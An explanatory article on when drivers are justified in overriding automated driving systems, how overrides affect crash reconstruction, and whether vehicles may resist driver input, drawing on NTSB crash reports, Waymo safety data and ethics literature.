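# Human override of automated driving: when it is justified, and how it affects crash reconstruction

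## Who is driving, and how control changes hands

Driving automation uses sensors, software and motors to do some or all of the work of driving a car, such as keeping in lane, holding a distance from the car ahead, braking, turning and changing lanes. In most private cars that have it, a person still sits behind the wheel and can take back control by pressing a pedal, turning the wheel or pushing a button. An override is an input of this kind that the system did not prompt and that takes some or all control away from it.

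An override is often over in a second, and it may prevent a crash, cause one or change nothing. Drivers need to know when they should intervene, investigators have to work out what the intervention did, and courts have to decide how it affects blame. These judgments all depend on how much of the driving the system was doing at the time and exactly what the person's foot or hand did to it.

### The levels, by what the person must do

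SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a person could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter here, and they are easiest to tell apart by the person's role rather than by how capable the car seems.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed together, while the driver supervises, watching the road the whole time and stepping in whenever necessary, with or without a warning. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, states that these systems assist drivers but "never replace the driver", so the driver remains responsible for control. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved stretches of road, but it is still Level 2, and they must keep their eyes on the road. Despite its name, Tesla's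 Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2 by the company's own classification, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary crash report from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

At Level 3 the system does all of the driving within set conditions, and the person may look away, read or watch a film. That person is the fallback user, who must resume driving when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4 the system can drive within its limits without a fallback user, so everyone on board can be a passenger.

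Strictly, only Levels 3 to 5 count as "automated driving systems", and Level 2 is driver assistance. But most of the crashes involving an override that investigators have examined were in Level 2 cars, based on a reading of the published investigations and not a count by level. So the driver who overrode the system was typically already responsible for the driving before the override.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which its makers built it to work. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, lists more than thirty conditions for BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, taken from the owner's handbook. The car must be in a traffic queue on an approved section of motorway, below 60 km/h, on a dry road, with a vehicle ahead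 and mobile phone reception. The driver must sit upright and wear no gloves. The car must also have enough washing fluid to clean the cameras and no snow on its roof aerials.

With a list like that, the domain can end for reasons that nobody in the car can see. Level 2 systems also have limits, which the UN regulation calls system boundaries. The regulation allows a Level 2 system to be unable to detect some of its own boundaries, which would be alarming at Level 3, provided the manufacturer documents them and satisfies the approval authority that safe operation does not suffer. Such a system can pass its limits without giving any sign, which is a large part of why the person has to keep watching.

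### Five events that are easy to confuse

People say "the driver took over" of several quite different things.

Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a crossing where a child stands at the kerb. The car does not slow or give an alert, and the driver brakes. This is a simple example of an unrequested override. Tesla's owner's manual chapter *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* allows drivers to override whenever they are "uncomfortable or uncertain about the system's intended course of action", so they need not be sure that the system is wrong.

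In a partial override, the driver takes over one part of the control, usually speed, while the system may still be performing another. On 19 June 2026, in Katy, Texas, the driver of a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged pressed the accelerator to 100%. The car passed 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, went straight where the road required a right turn, and hit a house, killing someone inside. The NTSB says the driver manually overrode the system, but does not specify in its preliminary account whether the system was still steering. The UN regulation classifies a Level 2 system as Level 1 while it is providing only steering or only speed control.

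In a requested takeover, the system alerts the driver before the driver takes control. During TNO's road tests near Düsseldorf, a BMW was driving itself at Level 3 in slow motorway traffic when it detected roadworks ahead. It displayed a message that Personal Pilot would end soon, followed by a sound and flashing lights. The test driver, who happened to be watching the road, resumed driving. His input was not an override, because he was responding to a request. The term "handover" covers the whole process, including the warnings and the time allowed. Separate experiments have examined whether that time is enough.

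Systems also disengage on their own. If something obscures a camera on a Tesla, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can disengage with a chime and an on-screen alert, and the driver must steer at once. When the system cannot steer, the message is "Self-Driving is Aborting" in one edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual and "Take over immediately" in another. The second message looks like a takeover request, and a driver might well describe it as one, but a Level 3 system normally keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. Under the UN rules, a Level 2 system that detects it is outside its boundaries goes to stand-by and notifies the driver immediately, so the warning may come at about the same time as the système stops helping. The system must give advance notice only when it detects that it is approaching a boundary.

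A disengagement can equally be the result of an override, as when the driver brakes and the system switches off. A bare record that the system was inactive at impact therefore settles very little about who or what ended its control. (The vocabulary does not help: in the UN regulation "driver disengagement" means an inattentive driver, not a system that has switched off.)

The last case is failure to intervene, in which control never changes hands. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two examples eight days apart. In the first, on 24 February 2024 in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise active struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph at night, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's data showed no braking or steering by either the driver or the system before impact. Investigators found that the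 infotainment screen had distracted the Ford's driver. Moments earlier, a Chevrolet ahead had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda, so a driver who was watching had at least some chance to react.

### What the pedals and the wheel do

Usually, braking ends the system's control, firm steering may end it, and pressing the accelerator overrides only its control of speed. The details vary by make and matter a good deal in crash reconstruction.

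Under the UN regulation, a driver who brakes harder than the system is already braking overrides its control of speed, and the system may not resume that control until the driver takes a separate action to restart it. This rule does not cover steering assistance, so manufacturers can choose whether braking ends that too. In a Tesla, pressing the brake disengages Full Self-Driving (Supervised) entirely. In a Ford, it puts BlueCruise into stand-by, while adaptive cruise control (which holds a speed and a following distance) and lane keeping "remain on". "On" probably means available here, not necessarily that the car still controls its speed. Unlike a Tesla driver, a Ford driver may still feel some steering assistance after braking.

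The UN regulation limits the steering force needed to override the system to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, and manufacturers can set it lower. They may also let the driver make a small correction, around a pothole for instance. The effect of a firmer turn again depends on the car. Turning force on a Tesla's wheel disengages the system. Nold (2023), in a presentation for Ford, distinguished between applying torque to the wheel to "override" the system and braking to "cancel" it. The regulation permits this kind of override, in which the system stays active in the background as long as the driver's input has priority.

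Under the UN rules, pressing the accelerator for more acceleration than the system is providing temporarily overrides speed control. The system then resumes, up to the maximum speed in force, without the separate action needed after braking. Tesla likewise leaves the accelerator off its list of ways to disengage. Pressing it raises the speed while the system stays active, and Tesla warns that the car may then fail to brake for obstacles, respond to traffic controls or hold its lane in bends.

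That last warning shows that speed and steering can't be neatly divided between driver and car. A system that plans a bend at one speed may not manage it at another, so a driver who takes over only the speed can impair the steering as well. Pressing the accelerator is not unusual. Tesla suggests pressing it lightly to "assist the system" when the car hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light. The same pedal can therefore nudge the system or fully override it, and only the depth and length of the press distinguish the two.

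Level 3 cars can require more than a pedal press to hand over control, because a person who has been reading may knock a pedal without meaning to drive. To leave Personal Pilot, a BMW driver has to hold the wheel and also press a button, use a pedal or actively steer. When the queue ahead sped up and the car told one TNO test driver to take over, he floored the accelerator with his hands only lightly touching the wheel. The car did not respond until he gripped the wheel. Van der Ploeg and colleagues judged this to be in line with UN Regulation 157, which governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems, but thought a spoken or audible prompt to grip the wheel would have helped.

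Level 2 also has an exception. Gear Live (2026), relaying other outlets' accounts of a new automatic swerve in some Teslas, reported that during the swerve the accelerator has no effect, the brake slows the car without cancelling the manoeuvre, and only forceful steering cancels it.

### What the public could use in late 2026

Level 2 systems were widely available, including Tesla's system, BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise. BlueCruise was approved in Great Britain, Germany and Spain as well as North America. Mercedes-Benz was selling MB.Drive Assist Pro, which drives from door to door under supervision, in China. DeMattia, in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, put the American launch of the company's hands-free motorway system, also Level 2, in spring 2027.

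The European manufacturers that had led Level 3 were withdrawing it. In September 2025 van der Ploeg and colleagues listed two brands with Level 3 cars on the market, Mercedes with the S-Class and EQS and BMW with the 7 Series. Both later dropped the option. The new S-Class of January 2026 and the revised EQS came without Drive Pilot, Mercedes's Level 3 system, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by the company's technology chief. Drive Pilot had cost German buyers €5,000 to €9,000 and was useful mainly in motorway jams in good weather. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW left its system off the facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand, though development continues. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 but shelved it before it went on sale, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉*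 (2026). A Level 3 car on a European or American road in late 2026 was therefore most likely an older S-Class, EQS or 7 Series.

Level 4 vehicles were available to ride in but not to own. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running driverless services in 14 American cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars carried no passenger for nearly half of their miles there, so much of the time nobody was on board to override the automation.

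The market thus has fewer mid-level systems, which alert a person to take over and rely on them to respond. Privately owned vehicles now mostly have Level 2 systems, where a supervising driver decides alone, often quickly, whether to intervene.

Each such decision raises three separate questions, as the crash in Katy shows. The first is whether the intervention was justified, given what the driver could see and know at the time. The second is what it caused. In Katy, that means asking whether the car would have slowed and turned right at the end of the street if the driver had left the pedal alone. The third is whether the driver, the manufacturer or both are responsible for the result. A driver can brake for an excellent reason and still cause the car behind to run into them, while recklessly pressing the accelerator may make no difference to a crash that would have happened anyway.

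## When a driver is justified in overriding the system

A "justified" override can be either permitted or required. A driver may brake because the car is following a lorry more closely than she likes, but nobody would fault her for leaving the brake alone. If she sees a child step off the kerb while the car holds its speed, she is required to brake. Dakota Digital Academy's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles*, an essay on whether anyone could have a duty to buy a self-driving car, explains that failing in a duty is automatically wrong, while a permitted act may be just one of several acceptable ones. It therefore takes a stronger case to show that a driver had to override than to show that he was free to. Some overrides are plainly wrong, such as swerving to frighten a passenger.

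A person's duties also depend on the role they have accepted. A Level 2 driver has agreed to supervise the system, so the driver in the second of the two BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB investigated was required to override it. In that crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph hit a Hyundai stopped in the left lane and pushed it into a stationary Toyota, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. The Ford's driver, who was impaired and probably using her phone, neither braked nor steered.

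A Level 3 user who is reading when a hazard appears has normally breached no duty, because the system has not issued a takeover request. If he looks up and sees the hazard, though, he probably has a duty to brake, simply because he can help. A Level 4 passenger is in much the same position as a bus passenger within reach of an emergency stop button.

It is only fair to require drivers to intervene if they have a real chance of doing so. Banks, Shaw and Large object in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that partly automated cars rely on drivers to monitor and step in even though drivers "may be ill-prepared to do so". They place part of the moral responsibility on the designers, who choose what the driver has to notice and how soon.

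### Being right and being reasonable

Suppose a woman supervising a Level 2 car on a bright afternoon sees a dark shape across the lane ahead. The car does not slow, so she brakes. The shape turns out to be the shadow of a road sign, and the system had correctly treated the road as clear.

Her override was unjustified on the facts, since it prevented nothing and made the cars behind her slow down. It was justified by what she could reasonably believe if a careful driver with her view and about a second to decide could have taken the shape for an obstacle. An investigator working out what the braking caused has to go by the facts, but anyone deciding whether she drove well has to consider what she could reasonably believe, because she could not act on information she didn't have.

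The facts can also justify an override when the driver's reasons don't, as when a man stamps on the brake as a joke and happens to spare a cyclist he never saw. The driver's belief must be reasonable as well as sincere. If the woman has driven past the same sign every sunny afternoon for a month, she should know about the shadow by now, and her belief, though honest, is no longer reasonable.

Now suppose the car brakes for the shadow instead, and she presses the accelerator so that the van behind doesn't hit her. The standard is the same, but a mistake would do far more harm. If the shape is a person lying in the road, she has overridden the braking that would have saved them. A driver therefore needs to be surer before overriding the system when being wrong would be more dangerous.

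### A test of expected harm

A simple calculation makes this more exact. Let q be the probability, given the driver's evidence, that the system will fail to handle the hazard. Let S be the harm if the system fails and the driver does not intervene, F the harm if the driver intervenes when the system would have failed, and O the harm if the driver intervenes when the system would have handled the hazard. Let the harm be zero if the system handles the hazard and the driver does not intervene.

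Leaving the system alone has an expected harm of q × S. Intervening has an expected harm of q × F + (1 − q) × O, because the driver doesn't know which of the two situations she is in. Intervening is the less harmful choice when

q × F + (1 − q) × O < q × S

which rearranges to

q > O / (O + S − F)

as long as S is greater than F, meaning that the intervention does some good when the system really is failing.

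Suppose S is 10 and F is 4, on any scale of harm. Gentle braking seldom hurts anyone, so if O is 1, the threshold is 1/7, or about 14%. A swerve in traffic can hit a car in the next lane, so if O is 6, the threshold is 6/12, or 50%. The woman who braked gently for the shadow could be wrong nearly six times out of seven and still do less harm, on average, than if she never braked on such occasions. If she had swerved, she would have needed to be right at least half the time.

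A correct intervention does not always end the danger, but people tend to imagine that it does, so F is easy to forget. In Philadelphia, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the same two stationary cars but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. F also rises towards S the longer the driver waits to intervene. If F is 9 instead of 4, even gentle braking has a threshold of 50%, because braking that late hardly helps.

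Hard braking can greatly reduce the risk of serious injury even when it comes too late to avoid a collision. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that starts full braking 146 feet from a stationary vehicle hits it at about 39 mph, which cuts the probability of serious or fatal injury from roughly 76% to less than 1%. The board was considering automatic braking, but the physics is the same when a driver brakes. Suppose, fairly pessimistically, that needless emergency braking on a motorway has a 1% chance of seriously injuring someone behind. A driver who thinks there is even slightly more than a 1% chance of a collision like the one in the NTSB's example should then brake hard.

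| Intervention | S | F | O | Less harmful when q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 10 | 4 | 1 | 14% |
| Swerve in traffic | 10 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| Gentle braking, begun very late | 10 | 9 | 1 | 50% |
| Emergency braking from 74 mph towards a stationary vehicle (chances in 100 of serious injury) | 76 | 1 | 1 | 1.3% |

These numbers are invented, except for S and F in the last row, and drivers don't do this calculation while driving. But the calculation supports a rule of thumb they can follow, which is to brake early on a mild suspicion and swerve only on a strong one.

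The test leaves out several considerations, including who gets hurt. It adds harm to the driver and harm to a cyclist together, so a swerve that moves a danger from the driver to the cyclist leaves the total unchanged. Dakota Digital Academy's *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists five factors that help determine whether a risk is acceptable: informed consent, whether people accept the risk voluntarily, the balance of benefits against harms, the availability of safer alternatives, and a just distribution of risks and advantages. The test covers the balance, and it covers the alternatives if the driver compares several manoeuvres. It leaves out consent, which the driver gave to some extent by setting off and the cyclist never gave to this driver. It also leaves out legal duty, since running a red light on an empty road is illegal even when the driver correctly judges that it will harm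 nobody.

### Sparrow and Howard's argument against human driving

If machines become better drivers than people, O may be large and q small nearly all the time, and taking the wheel starts to look like an imposition on everyone else. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, follow this thought to the conclusion that human driving should eventually be illegal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

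1. Anyone who drives a car puts other people's lives at risk.
2. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to impose risks on others who have not consented is much weaker. It extends, at most, to risks that are necessary for the benefits of motor travel.
3. Once driverless vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, people can have those benefits without a human at the wheel.
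4. A person who then takes the wheel imposes an unnecessary extra risk on others, which is wrong.

At that point the human driver has become, in their phrase, "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". An override is a small instance of taking the wheel, so the argument seems to count against overrides too.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Philosophers have generally treated driving as such a clear case of permissible risk that most would reject an ethical theory that forbade it. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* suggests taking more seriously the possibility that driving is sometimes impermissible. Anyone who does so will find Sparrow and Howard's conclusion easier to accept.

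The second premise is easier to dispute. Sparrow and Howard defend it by citing public support for laws against drink-driving and passive smoking. But they admit that traffic law allows a lot of avoidable danger, since lower speed limits would save lives. Concern about road deaths hasn't produced much support for compulsory speed limiters either. They answer that people see a limiter as taking something away from drivers and driverless technology as giving them something. That may well predict what voters will accept, but it doesn't show that the avoidable risk is wrong in one case and tolerable in the other.

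An automated car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers, because a small share of young or reckless drivers cause most road deaths. Sparrow and Howard expect manufacturers to close this gap quickly, and they think governments should go by total deaths in any case. That is a reasonable basis for transport policy, but it is less helpful in judging whether a sober driver with a thirty-year record of safe driving was justified in overriding the system by braking.

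Sparrow and Howard apply the argument to cars that need no supervision. They regard cars that do need it as dangerous, because someone supervising a car that is 99.9% reliable will soon stop paying attention. By their reasoning, a Level 2 car needs its driver to stay alert and step in.

### The evidence that machines are safer

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides a good test of the third premise. The researchers, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report almost every scrape to the federal regulator, while people in the United States leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the counts comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving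 Level 4 vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which drove about 50 million miles in total.

Waymo vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower. Their rate for crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but the researchers included every "maybe" in Waymo's crash rate, and earlier studies using other methods reached similar results.

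For city streets, the third premise has good support as a claim about crashes in general, but Sparrow and Howard's version concerns third parties, for whom there is little data. Waymo's driverless cars had one reportable crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. The cyclist rate was 19% above the human one, with a margin of error from 62% lower to almost four times as high. There were no deaths, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one fatal crash over the same distance. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so part of the fall in injuries comes from having nobody inside to hurt, and a car's own occupants are not third parties.

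Teoh and colleagues note that the human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe". The results also don't cover other companies' vehicles or motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time. Most importantly, the Waymo cars had nobody at the wheel who could have overridden them.

There is little sign that automation has lowered crash rates in cars whose drivers can and do override it. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police reports from 17 American states to compare Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems to those with only emergency braking or lane departure prevention. She looked at crashes that Level 2 should help prevent, on the motorways where drivers mostly use it. BMWs with Level 2 did not have significantly fewer lane departure crashes than those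 with lane departure prevention alone. Nissans with Level 2 crashed less on motorways, but they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or below, where the system would rarely have been on. Something else about those cars or their owners may explain the difference.

Cicchino knew which cars had the systems but not whether drivers were using them when they crashed, and the cars date from 2013 to 2019. Her study therefore can't rule out a benefit from newer systems. The one encouraging result she cites is from a field study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise engaged than without it in similar conditions, but less hard braking doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes. In 2026 the NTSB still called the safety benefits of Level 2 "more questionable" than those of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, and said any benefit has to be weighed against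 the distraction Level 2 encourages.

Tesla's own figures look much better. Fortune (2026) reports the company's claim that in the third quarter of 2025 its cars had one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, its driver assistance package, in use, and about one per 963,000 miles without it. Some of this difference comes from where people use Autopilot. According to Cicchino, interstate highways carried 26% of American traffic in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, so their crash rate was about a third of that on other roads. A system that people used only on interstates could therefore look three times as safe as driving on other roads even if it prevented no crashes. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, raises the same problem with the company's figures for Full Self-Driving, along with differences in drivers, vehicles and locations. In June 2026, two American senators complained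 to the regulator, in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), that Tesla was comparing new vehicles with the whole national fleet and comparing different kinds of crashes.

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, takes a more favourable view of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which it approved after more than 18 months of tests. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* calls the system "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems", crediting its strict monitoring of the driver. That is a low bar given Cicchino's findings. RDW also states that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety, a claim that the European Transport Safety Council's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) specifically challenges. Correct use includes taking over when necessary, so even if RDW is right, part of the safety benefit comes from drivers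 who override the system.

Every Level 2 crash rate likewise measures the combined performance of driver and system, including all the times the driver intervened. Even a very low rate would not show that the system would do better without those interventions.

### Whether a better average settles a single case

Even if a system is safer than the average driver, or than nearly all drivers, a driver deciding whether to brake can see things that the average leaves out. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of American state highway safety offices, saying that people should judge these technologies on data from millions of miles and not on one viral video. He is right about how to decide whether to allow a fleet on the road, but that data doesn't settle whether a driver should brake at a particular moment.

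A hypothetical system fails to stop for one pedestrian in every 1,000. In about five of the 999 encounters it handles successfully, the car has not yet begun to slow at a certain distance from the pedestrian. A driver who reaches that distance without the car slowing is therefore in one of about six such encounters per 1,000, and one of those six is a real failure. For her, q has just risen from 0.1% to about 17%. On the invented numbers above, that is enough to justify gentle braking but not a swerve.

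The average still matters because she has to start from it. If the system failed only once in 100,000 encounters and was slow to react just as often as before, the same sight would give a q of about 0.2%, and she would do better not even to brake unless the possible harm was very great. So Sparrow and Howard are right that overriding becomes harder to justify as the system improves, because the driver needs stronger evidence. They also expect courts to hold drivers negligent if the system was less likely to crash "in general, or in this particular situation". A driver with good evidence of a failure in progress could be found negligent under the first test but not the second.

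A defender of automation could reply that people are bad at estimating q, and that never interfering would save more lives than relying on their judgement. This may be true of some Level 4 cars, but showing it would require data on overrides, and the available data are easy to misread. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted crashes of Level 4 and 5 vehicles for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 8 of 24 cases where a safety driver had deliberately disengaged the system, and in 8 of 242 cases with no safety driver.

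Safety drivers tend to disengage the system when something is already going wrong, and interventions that prevented a crash don't appear in the crash count, so these figures can make human override look worse than it is. A fair comparison would need to include near misses. Espeland presents the figures as descriptive only and makes no safety claims from them.

### The occupant's right to decide

The case for letting people override the system can rest on personal autonomy as well as safety. The philosopher Jason Millar, writing in The Conversation, imagines a car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a tunnel, when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its occupant. Millar calls this an end-of-life decision for the occupant. He notes that in medicine such decisions belong to the patient, who may refuse chemotherapy even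 if the doctors would choose otherwise. He describes it as "paternalism by design" when engineers make the decision in advance for everyone.

Millar mostly discusses who chooses the car's programming, but his reasoning can be extended to an occupant who wants to take control from the car. By that reasoning, the occupant has some claim to override even a system with a better safety record than their own, just as a competent patient may refuse the treatment with the better odds.

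The medical comparison weakens as soon as someone else is in danger. A patient who refuses chemotherapy risks only her own life. The person in the tunnel case is choosing between his life and the child's, and he has no more authority over the child's than the engineers do. A closer comparison would be a patient with a dangerous infection who refuses to stay in isolation, and few doctors would leave that entirely to the patient. Autonomy therefore gives a driver wide freedom over risks to himself, such as a slower journey or a rougher ride. Over risks to others it gives him roughly what Sparrow and Howard's second premise allows, which isn't much. (Whether a car should be able to refuse his input is a separate matter, since he may be wrong to override and still be entitled to controls that work.)

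### Four hard cases

**Overriding to speed.** A driver late for work presses the accelerator because the car keeps to the speed limit. The system is coping, so q is close to zero, while O grows as she speeds up. Under the test, she should not override. Her autonomy doesn't justify it either, because the people in the crossings ahead have not agreed to bear extra risk so that she can get to work on time. Accelerating briefly to get clear of a lorry that is drifting into the lane may be justified, even if it takes the car over the limit.

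A car can break traffic law while its automated system is engaged. In Philadelphia, the Ford was traveling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone with BlueCruise engaged, and its driver had a duty to everyone else to override the system and slow down. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the car's collision warning and automatic braking would have been more likely to alert her sooner or make the crash less severe.

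**Obeying a police officer.** If an officer waves traffic through a red light and the car stays put, the driver should carefully override the system. This applies even if the system has an outstanding record, because that record was built mostly at junctions without an officer. Overriding usually passes the harm test too, since the officer may know about a crash or a fire around the corner. But if an officer signals the car to stop on an empty road at three in the morning, driving on would endanger nobody, so the harm test gives no reason to brake. The driver must still stop, because the duty comes from the officer's authority. The driver's own preference carries no weight here. If the officer turns out to be an impostor in a convincing uniform, the override was still reasonable.

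**Making way for an ambulance.** The benefit goes to a patient the driver will never meet, so S has to include the harm of delaying the ambulance. Pulling over to the kerb, like gentle braking, has a small O and a low threshold. Entering a junction against a red light is more like the swerve, because it shifts part of the patient's danger to the cross traffic. A driver may well be required to pull over but wrong to enter the junction.

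Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts, using the example of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with solid double lines and an empty oncoming lane. The experts consistently put safety first but treated compliance with traffic rules as more flexible. By that standard, edging over a painted line to let the ambulance through is acceptable if the space is clear. The study was about how the vehicle should behave, but it would be odd to hold a driver who overrides it to a stricter standard.

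**Saving oneself by endangering a pedestrian.** The car is braking hard towards a wall, and the driver swerves towards a pedestrian on the pavement. If the pedestrian would die in the driver's place, F equals S, so swerving does not reduce the harm and no value of q can justify it. If the pedestrian would be badly hurt but survive, with S at 10 and both F and O at 9, for example, the threshold is 90%. Even this calculation is too favourable to the driver, because it ignores that the pedestrian was in no danger until he turned the wheel. Millar's argument does not justify the swerve either. At most, the driver can say that he panicked, which may excuse what he did but does not justify it.

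A driver's autonomy counts for a great deal when he overrides the system to protect someone else at his own expense. If he is alone in the car and steers into a wall to spare a child, he is sacrificing his own safety, which he has the right to do. Most people would consider this permissible and admirable, but not required. If his daughter is in the back seat, the decision is no longer his alone to make, because he would be sacrificing her safety too.

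## Whether the vehicle may refuse or limit an override

Even when a driver is wrong to override the system, she can object if the car refuses. But cars already ignore some control inputs, and few people would want that to stop. For example, the Level 3 BMW keeps control until the driver grips the wheel.

A car can resist a driver's input to different degrees. It can filter out an accidental touch, or correct a pedal error in which the driver means to brake but presses the accelerator to the floor. It can also cap a reckless input, for example by limiting the car's speed. The strongest form of resistance is refusing a deliberate decision, such as by holding the lane while an alert driver tries to steer out of it.

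The case for resisting an override is strongest when the driver did not intend it. A driver who brushes the wheel did not mean to steer, and one who presses the wrong pedal wants the opposite of what it does, so resisting helps them both. The case is weaker when a driver speeds deliberately, because only the danger to other people can justify stopping him. It is weakest when an alert driver steers out of the lane, because he may have seen something that the sensors missed.

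The harm test for overriding also works in reverse. Let p be the probability that the driver's input is a mistake, M the harm that resisting prevents if it is one, and R the harm that resisting causes if the driver was right. Resisting does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to

p > R / (R + M)

Suppose a driver parked a metre from a shop window floors the accelerator. Hardly anyone has a good reason to do that, and a driver who does loses only a few seconds if the car resists. If R is 1 and M is 10, the threshold is about 9%. Now suppose the car is on a level crossing, with the barrier down in front of it and a train coming, and the driver floors the accelerator to break through. If the sensors mistake the barrier for a wall, the software cannot distinguish the two situations, but R might now be 100, which raises the threshold to 91%. These numbers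 are also invented, but they show why a device that is right to resist in a car park can be deadly on a level crossing.

### The guardian angel experiment

*Designing a Guardian Angel* (Maurer, Erbach and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which a simulated car overrode 24 people who were driving it manually. The volunteers came from Bosch and a German university. Twenty were under 40, and all but one rated their affinity for technology as high or very high.

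On one route, a police car crossed at high speed just as the driver pulled away from a stop line, and the simulated car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On another route, the researchers asked drivers to photograph the scenery and text a friend so that they would miss a road sign. The car then braked hard and turned left at the last moment to save them a detour. On each route, half of the drivers heard beeps and half heard a spoken explanation.

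Afterwards, 23 of the 24 drivers wanted a car that could override them to prevent a crash. The remaining driver thought he had the situation under control and said the beeping made him feel he had done something wrong. Another driver responded to the spoken explanation with "don't talk nonsense! You're lying!", but everyone in his group wanted the feature, so he must have wanted it too. Opinions on the automatic turn were mixed, and drivers resisted it with the steering wheel and both pedals.

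When the researchers asked about trust and control in general terms, only eight participants preferred to hand control to the car in critical situations, while ten said it would depend and six wanted to drive without automation. These answers don't strictly contradict the earlier ones, because a person can welcome a particular rescue without agreeing to let the car overrule her whenever its software detects danger.

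The 23 votes in favour are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers staged an emergency in which the car was right, and nobody experienced a mistaken override. Fourteen participants said they would stop using the technology if it behaved erratically and lost their trust, and only two said they would use it again.

Nearly all the drivers wanted a warning before the car took over, but an emergency may not leave time for one. Some were also unsure what to do once the danger had passed, and one asked, "may I now drive again?"

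### When the car should give control back

*When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle* (Narayanan, 2019) proposes rules for taking control from a driver and returning it. The hypothetical car has three sensors that measure distance to the vehicle ahead, lane position and speed. Software converts each reading into degrees of low and high risk using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Speeds up to 40 mph are entirely low risk and speeds of 80 mph or more are entirely high risk, so 60 mph is half of each.

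Under one set of rules, based on duty, it is right for the car to take control when all three risks are high and wrong when all three are low. A second set is used to judge whether taking control would be good or bad, given its effect on the driver's autonomy. The car should take control if both sets favour it, and give control back once both oppose it again. In a simulation that produced 308 samples, the rules favoured taking control in 61 and gave no reason to do so in 227. The result was unclear in the other 20.

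Narayanan's most useful idea is that the vehicle's justification for taking control ends when the danger has passed. If a car takes control to swerve around a pedestrian, doing so successfully does not justify keeping control for the rest of the trip.

The rules would fail in an ordinary emergency. Because all three risks must be high, a car heading for a stationary lorry while perfectly centred in its lane falls into the grey area, however fast it is going. None of the sensors measures whether the driver is awake, so the rules could return control to someone who has fainted. Narayanan chose the numbers only for demonstration and leaves the real ones to designers. The paper also claims that the system limits human bias by learning rules from its own simulations, but those learned rules largely reproduce the thresholds Narayanan put in.

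### What existing devices do

Carmakers already sell devices that resist the driver in one narrow situation, when the driver presses the wrong pedal. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than younger ones to make this mistake. In British crash data, seven in eight such errors involve cars with automatic transmission.

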